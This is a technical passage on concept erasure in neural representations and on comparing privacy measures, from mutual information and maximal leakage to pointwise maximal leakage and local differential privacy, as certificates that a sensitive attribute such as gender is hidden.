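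A linear classifier with more than two outputs can break a linear guarantee. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell study this case in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022). If the concept and the downstream label are both binary, and no thresholded linear probe can predict the concept, then the predicted label reveals little about it. (Equal class means don't rule out such a probe, as the 75% probe for the two signs showed.) Earlier work had assumed that the same holds for any number of downstream labels.

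In Ravfogel and colleagues' counterexample, the points lie in four quadrants, and the quadrant determines the concept. A linear classifier with four outputs can predict the quadrant. The same method works for the two signs S₁ and S₂. The four scores ±S₁ ± S₂ are all linear, the largest one identifies the pair of signs, and the pair determines C. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to K regions and prove that some linear classifier with K outputs produces labels with nearly 1 bit of usable information about C. The nonlinear step is taking the largest score. This result matters in practice because a language model's final layer is a linear classifier with one output for each token in its vocabulary.

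Kernel erasure fails in a similar way when the attacker uses a different kernel. In the experiments in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), removing gender from one kernel's feature space protected reasonably well against probes with that kernel, but neural networks and probes with other kernels still recovered it.

This happens because a probe's features depend on its kernel and the kernel's parameters, and a more complex kernel may not include the features of a simpler one. Suppose Z is either +1 or −1 and C = Z. The only feature of the quadratic kernel (z·z′)² is Z², which is always 1, so a probe with this kernel can't extract any information about C, but a linear probe can recover C exactly.

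One response is to repeat the erasure after every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer's input, run the erased vectors through that layer, fit LEACE again to the result, and so on through the network. They tested the method by removing part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from language models. The average loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The models evidently rely on linearly readable part-of-speech information.

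Scrubbing guarantees equal class means at the input of each layer, up to sampling error. Inside a layer, the network can still compute the concept from nonlinear traces and use it before the next erasure. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to store the concept nonlinearly. They also conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data are generated, no tractable edit can block every nonlinear probe and keep the useful content of an activation.

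## Do privacy measures make better certificates than mutual information?

Some privacy measures make better certificates than mutual information when a few people could be badly exposed, because mutual information averages over everyone. But these certificates are no easier to obtain. Each requires a release that either has few possible values or includes random noise of a known kind, and the strictest measures cannot be certified from samples even when Z has only two values.

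### Two leaks of 0.01 bits

Suppose a concept, such as a gender label, has two equally common values, and two representations each leak 0.01 bits about it. In the exposure leak, Z equals the label for a random 1% of people and is blank for everyone else. In the hint leak, Z is a copy of the label that has a 44.1% chance of being wrong for each person.

An auditor who certifies mutual information reports the same number for the exposure leak and the hint leak. But on the 397,340 biographies, the exposure leak would reveal the gender of about 3,970 people with certainty, while the hint leak never lets an attacker be more than 55.9% sure of anyone's gender.

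### Four other ways to measure a leak

The simplest alternative is the total variation distance between the two classes, which cryptographers call the attacker's advantage. It is 0.01 for the exposure leak and 0.118 for the hint leak. An attacker who has to guess for everybody is right 50.5% of the time with the exposure leak and 55.9% with the hint leak, so the hint leak is much worse by this measure.

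Maximal leakage comes from Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. Their attacker wants to guess some discrete secret U that depends on the protected variable, can check whether the guess is right, and does not tell the designer what U is. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Z can multiply the chance of a correct guess, over all such secrets. This sounds impossible to compute, but Issa and colleagues prove that for finite variables it reduces to

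L(C→Z) = log Σ_z max_c p(z|c)

For a two-valued concept, the sum equals 1 + TV, so L = log₂(1 + TV) bits. That gives 0.014 bits for the exposure leak and 0.160 bits for the hint leak.

The attacker's free choice of U matters when the concept is unbalanced. Suppose 90% of people have label 0, and Z is the copy that is wrong 44.1% of the time. The best guess of the label is 0 whatever Z is, so Z does not help the attacker guess it. Now let U be a secret with ten equally likely values, nine of them held by people with label 0 and one by people with label 1. A guess without Z is right 10% of the time, and a guess with Z is right 11.2% of the time, so the factor is again 1.118. Maximal leakage therefore depends on which labels can occur but not on how common they are.

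Maximal leakage fixes a weakness of mutual information for small groups. The earlier rule, which approved 77.5% of a minority making up 1% of the population and 22.5% of everyone else, has less than 0.01 bits of mutual information with group membership but a maximal leakage of 0.63 bits.

Maximal leakage is still an average over the values of Z, which is why the exposure leak scores so low. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define the same quantity for a single released value:

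ℓ(C→z) = log max_c [p(c|z) / p(c)]

For each value of Z, ℓ limits the factor by which seeing that value can improve the chance that any guess is right. Saeidian and colleagues show that the limit still holds if the attacker maximises some other non-negative reward. In the exposure leak, ℓ is 1 bit for the 1% of people whose label is released and 0 for the rest. In the hint leak, it is 0.160 bits for everybody. A designer can limit ℓ for every value of Z, which is ε-PML, or allow a small probability δ of exceeding the limit.

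Local differential privacy is the strictest of the four. A release is ε-locally differentially private if

p(z|c) ≤ e^ε · p(z|c′) for every z and every pair of labels c and c′

The secret here is the concept, whereas the usual definition treats the whole input as the secret and has x and x′ in place of c and c′. Seeing Z can change the odds between two possible secrets by a factor of at most e^ε, so everyone can plausibly deny having either. For the hint leak, ε = ln(0.559/0.441) = 0.236. For the exposure leak, ε is infinite, because the probability of releasing "woman" is zero for men.

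| Measure | Exposure leak | Hint leak |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total variation advantage | 0.010 | 0.118 |
| Maximal leakage (bits) | 0.014 | 0.160 |
| Pointwise maximal leakage, worst value (bits) | 1 | 0.160 |
| Local differential privacy, ε (nats) | infinite | 0.236 |

The ranking of the two leaks reverses partway down the table. The hint leak is more than ten times worse than the exposure leak by advantage and maximal leakage, but the exposure leak reaches the maximum on the two worst-case measures. An employer who wants to be sure that a hiring model isn't biased by gender should worry more about the hint leak, while someone who has promised each person that their gender will stay hidden should worry more about the exposure leak, especially if the exposed 1% are always the people with an unusual kind of biography rather than a random group.

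### Which guarantees imply which

For a fixed population, three of the measures line up in one chain. Mutual information is the average of log [p(z|c)/p(z)] over pairs. Replacing c by the label that maximises the ratio can only raise the average, and the result is the average of ℓ. By Jensen's inequality, this is at most the logarithm of the average of e^ℓ, which is maximal leakage. An average can't exceed the largest value, so

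I(Z;C) ≤ E[ℓ(C→Z)] ≤ L(C→Z) ≤ max_z ℓ(C→z)

Local differential privacy is above the chain. Saeidian and colleagues show that ε-local differential privacy limits ℓ to −log(p_min + e^(−ε)(1 − p_min)), where p_min is the share of the rarest label. With ε = 0.236 and balanced labels, this limit is 0.160 bits, the same as the value for the hint leak.

None of these implications holds in reverse. If the exposure leak affects one person in a million instead of one in a hundred, mutual information and maximal leakage are nearly zero, but ℓ is still 1 bit for the exposed person. Issa and colleagues also prove that no fixed multiple of mutual information bounds maximal leakage. Maximal leakage is 16 times mutual information for the hint leak, and 53 times for a fainter hint with 0.001 bits of mutual information.

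A bounded ℓ doesn't imply local differential privacy either. In an example from Saeidian and colleagues, X has n equally likely values, one of which never produces the first output. With n = 100, no output leaks more than 0.015 bits, but that single zero probability makes ε infinite. They call this overly pessimistic, since ε is also infinite when X itself is published. Song and Oechtering (2026), in *Worst-Case Utility Privacy Mechanism via Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, deliberately use such zeros to rule out the least useful outputs while keeping a strict limit on ℓ.

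Local differential privacy gives a much better bound on mutual information than the chain does. Let p and q be the distributions of Z for two secrets. Then

1. For any event E, p(E) ≤ e^ε q(E), and for its complement 1 − q(E) ≤ e^ε(1 − p(E)). Together these limit p(E) − q(E) to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is tanh(ε/2), so TV(p,q) ≤ tanh(ε/2).
2. The two KL divergences add up to Σ(p − q)·log(p/q). The logarithm lies between −ε and ε, and Σ|p − q| is 2·TV, so the sum is at most 2ε·tanh(ε/2).
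3. Mutual information is at most the average divergence between the distributions for two independently drawn secrets, by convexity. Averaging over both orders gives half the sum from step 2.

The mutual information I is therefore at most ε·tanh(ε/2) ≤ ε²/2 nats. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) sharpens this to about ε²/8 nats for small ε, which is 0.010 bits at ε = 0.236. An exact formula in *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation* (2016) shows that for two equally likely values, the noisy copy leaks as much information as ε allows.

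Many practical systems satisfy only (ε,δ)-differential privacy, which requires p(E) ≤ e^ε q(E) + δ for every event E. With ε = 0, this means the total variation distance is at most δ, so the exposure leak is (0, 0.01)-private. For a yes-or-no concept, the δ is harmless on average, since a 1% chance of revealing one bit adds 0.01 bits. But a 1% chance of releasing a whole input, such as a biography with 250 bits of entropy, leaks 2.5 bits. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that (ε,δ)-differential privacy gives no effective limit on the information about a database, even as ε goes to zero and δ is exponentially small.

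The pointwise guarantee with a δ can also fail after later processing that adds no information. In the exposure leak, ℓ = 0 for 99% of people. Suppose a later step replaces each blank with a random label. Every released value is now a label that is right 50.5% of the time, so ℓ is 0.014 bits for everybody, and the share of people over the limit of 0 rises from 1% to 100%, even though total mutual information falls to 0.00007 bits. Saeidian and colleagues point out that their (ε,δ) guarantee can break in this way, and they define a variant over events that survives later processing. Erasure needs a guarantee that does, because other models will process Z.

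### The same ingredient, and the same obstacle

The impossibility result for continuous Z also applies to the privacy measures. The hidden cells push all four to their maximum (1 for advantage, 1 bit for maximal leakage and ℓ, and infinity for ε), so a valid distribution-free upper bound on any of them must equal that maximum nearly every time.

With finitely many outputs, the counting method for total variation also certifies maximal leakage. The 64-output encoder with a certified distance of 0.030 has a maximal leakage of at most log₂ 1.030 = 0.043 bits. But counting cannot certify ε or the largest ℓ. Suppose one of the 64 outputs occurs for one woman in a million and never for men. An audit of 50,000 women misses it 95% of the time, but that output alone makes ε infinite and ℓ equal to 1 bit. No audit can rule out such an output, because any sample could miss it. Allowing a small δ solves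 this, but it means tolerating a few exposed people.

Researchers who test differential privacy have met the same obstacle. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) show that if someone with only black-box access to an algorithm can efficiently verify its privacy guarantee, an attacker can efficiently break that guarantee. Giving the tester an untrusted description of the algorithm doesn't reduce the number of queries to a feasible level. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that even disproving pure differential privacy is impossible in general from black-box access.

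Issa and colleagues prove that no sample size is enough to estimate maximal leakage without a known lower bound θ on the probability of every value the secret can take, because a rare value can dominate the maximum in the formula before it has appeared often enough to measure. When the secret is a concept with a few labels, θ is the share of the rarest label, and an auditor who only wants to avoid underestimating the leak needs a number of samples that grows with 1/θ but not with the number of outputs. When the secret is the whole biography, θ is too small for this to be practical. Issa and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer systems they can analyse to complicated ones they only believe to be secure.

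So the certificate again has to come from a release whose randomness the designer knows. If p(z|x) satisfies ε-local differential privacy for every pair of inputs, the same ε guarantee holds for the concept in every population, because p(z|c) is an average of p(z|x) over inputs. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) uses this same chain, C → X → Z, to bound what private views reveal about a hidden variable that generates the data.

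The clipped vector with Gaussian noise from the earlier section shows how much the choice of measure matters. With noise of 8.5 times the clipping length, mutual information with the whole input is at most 0.01 bits. The release has no finite bound under pure local differential privacy, because the ratio of two densities grows without limit in the tail of the noise. Its maximal leakage about the input depends on the dimension, and is about 4.7 bits with 768 coordinates and a population that can produce any vector of the allowed length. A guess at some very rare fact could then become up to 26 times as likely to be right. The same release's maximal leakage about a two-valued concept is at most 0.13 bits, because the advantage is at most 0.094.

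### Hiding a record or hiding an attribute

Differential privacy in its original form doesn't address erasure. It requires that adding, removing or changing one person's record in a database barely alters the distribution of a computation's output. A language model trained this way on the biographies would reveal little about whether Nancy Lee's was among them. But a probe could still read the writer's gender from the model's activations on a new biography, because the model learned from thousands of other people how women's and men's biographies differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes more generally that differential privacy permits inferences about a person that follow from population statistics rather than from that person's own data.

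*Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) shows that (ε,δ)-differential privacy can be restated as a limit on mutual information. The limit applies to what the output reveals about one entry to an attacker who already knows all the others, and it must hold for every distribution of the data. Erasure certificates differ in that they usually cover one attribute in a fixed population.

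The local form applies to a single person's vector, but it protects everything in the vector equally. With ε = 0.236, the bound derived above allows at most 0.04 bits about the whole biography, so nearly all information about occupation is lost along with gender. Randomised response, the standard way to release a value from a finite list, outputs the true value with probability e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε) and otherwise a random other one. For FARE's kind of encoder with k = 64 outputs and the same ε, it releases the true output 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random pick. With the counting certificate, the encoder can release its true output every time and still have a similar cap on gender probes, provided it has balanced the groups.

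This strictness has practical consequences. Saeidian and colleagues cite a report that Apple's deployment of local differential privacy had a daily budget as high as ε = 16. At that value, the guarantee still formally holds but constrains almost nothing, because the general bound allows an attacker to be 99.99999% sure of a yes-or-no secret.

One can require the ratio limit only between labels, as the table of the two leaks does. This hides the label, as intended, but the limit then depends on p(z|c), which the designer doesn't know, so the guarantee no longer holds for every population. Pointwise leakage about the concept also depends on p(z|c), and on the label shares as well. Saeidian and colleagues argue that label shares are often public or easy to estimate. That is true for gender, but it doesn't help with estimating the class densities of a 768-dimensional vector. *Privacy Mechanism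 Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) studies how to design releases with a pointwise guarantee when only an empirical estimate of the data distribution is available.

### Adding up releases

The best argument for mutual information is the chain rule, which keeps the total leakage small over several releases. Suppose an attacker receives 25 independent copies like the one in the hint leak, all about the same person. Together they leak at most 0.25 bits, which caps the attacker's accuracy at 79%. A majority vote is right about 72% of the time, so the cap is reasonably close.

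The other measures also add up over independent releases, but they start from larger values. Maximal leakage totals 4.0 bits, more than the 1 bit that a yes-or-no concept can leak. For local differential privacy, ε rises to 5.9, which allows 99.7% accuracy. Sharper results narrow this gap by using the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of its worst value, which brings the measure back towards an average.

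Mutual information also suits questions about bias. A company that wants to know how far gender can influence its model's decisions across all applicants is asking about an average, and the exposure leak would hardly change those decisions. Unlike the worst-case measures, mutual information splits cleanly into the leak and the useful content.

Issa and colleagues argue against mutual information as a measure of leakage with an example from Geoffrey Smith. The secret is a random 64-bit number. One system outputs the number itself if it is divisible by 8 and outputs 1 otherwise. Another always outputs the first nine bits. The mutual information is 8.2 bits for the first system and 9 bits for the second, so by this measure the second leaks slightly more. But an attacker can guess the entire number with probability at least one in eight under the first system, and only 1 in 2⁵⁵ under the second.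 Maximal leakage is 61 bits for the first system and 9 bits for the second, so it ranks the first as worse.

That gap arises only when the secret has many values. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, Fano's inequality shows that an attacker's accuracy can't rise far above chance while mutual information is small, so Smith's objection is much weaker. The exposure leak is still a problem, because mutual information measures how much information leaks but not whether it all comes from the same few people. A certificate for total variation has the same limitation. If the harm lies in exposing individuals, the designer should limit ℓ for all but a stated fraction of outputs, using the version of this guarantee that still holds after later processing.

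### Work on representations since 2025

Little recent work applies these measures to neural representations. As of October 2026, pointwise and maximal leakage appear mostly in theoretical papers on data releases with a known table of probabilities, and no published work seems to use either one to certify a language model's erased activations.

*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) studies a closely related problem, how to compress representations so that they stay useful for a task but are statistically independent of a sensitive variable. The choice of measure doesn't matter at exact independence, because all five measures are zero there. They differ only in the values they give to small departures from independence, which every erasure fitted to data has.

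Two papers use advantage or mutual information with a trained adversary instead of a known release. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies image generators, bounds residual leakage by the error of a discriminator, a classifier trained to detect the concept. The leakage goes to zero as the discriminator's accuracy approaches chance, but this certifies the advantage only if the discriminator is the best possible one. The paper also argues that an erased concept cannot return when a prompt combines it with other concepts, provided the concepts are disentangled. The two signs show why this condition matters.

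*RESFL* (2025) trains models across many devices and uses a gradient-reversing adversary to remove a sensitive attribute from the representation. It gives an information-theoretic guarantee on the representation and correctly distinguishes this from a differential privacy guarantee on the training. But the information-theoretic guarantee, too, holds only if the adversary is optimal.
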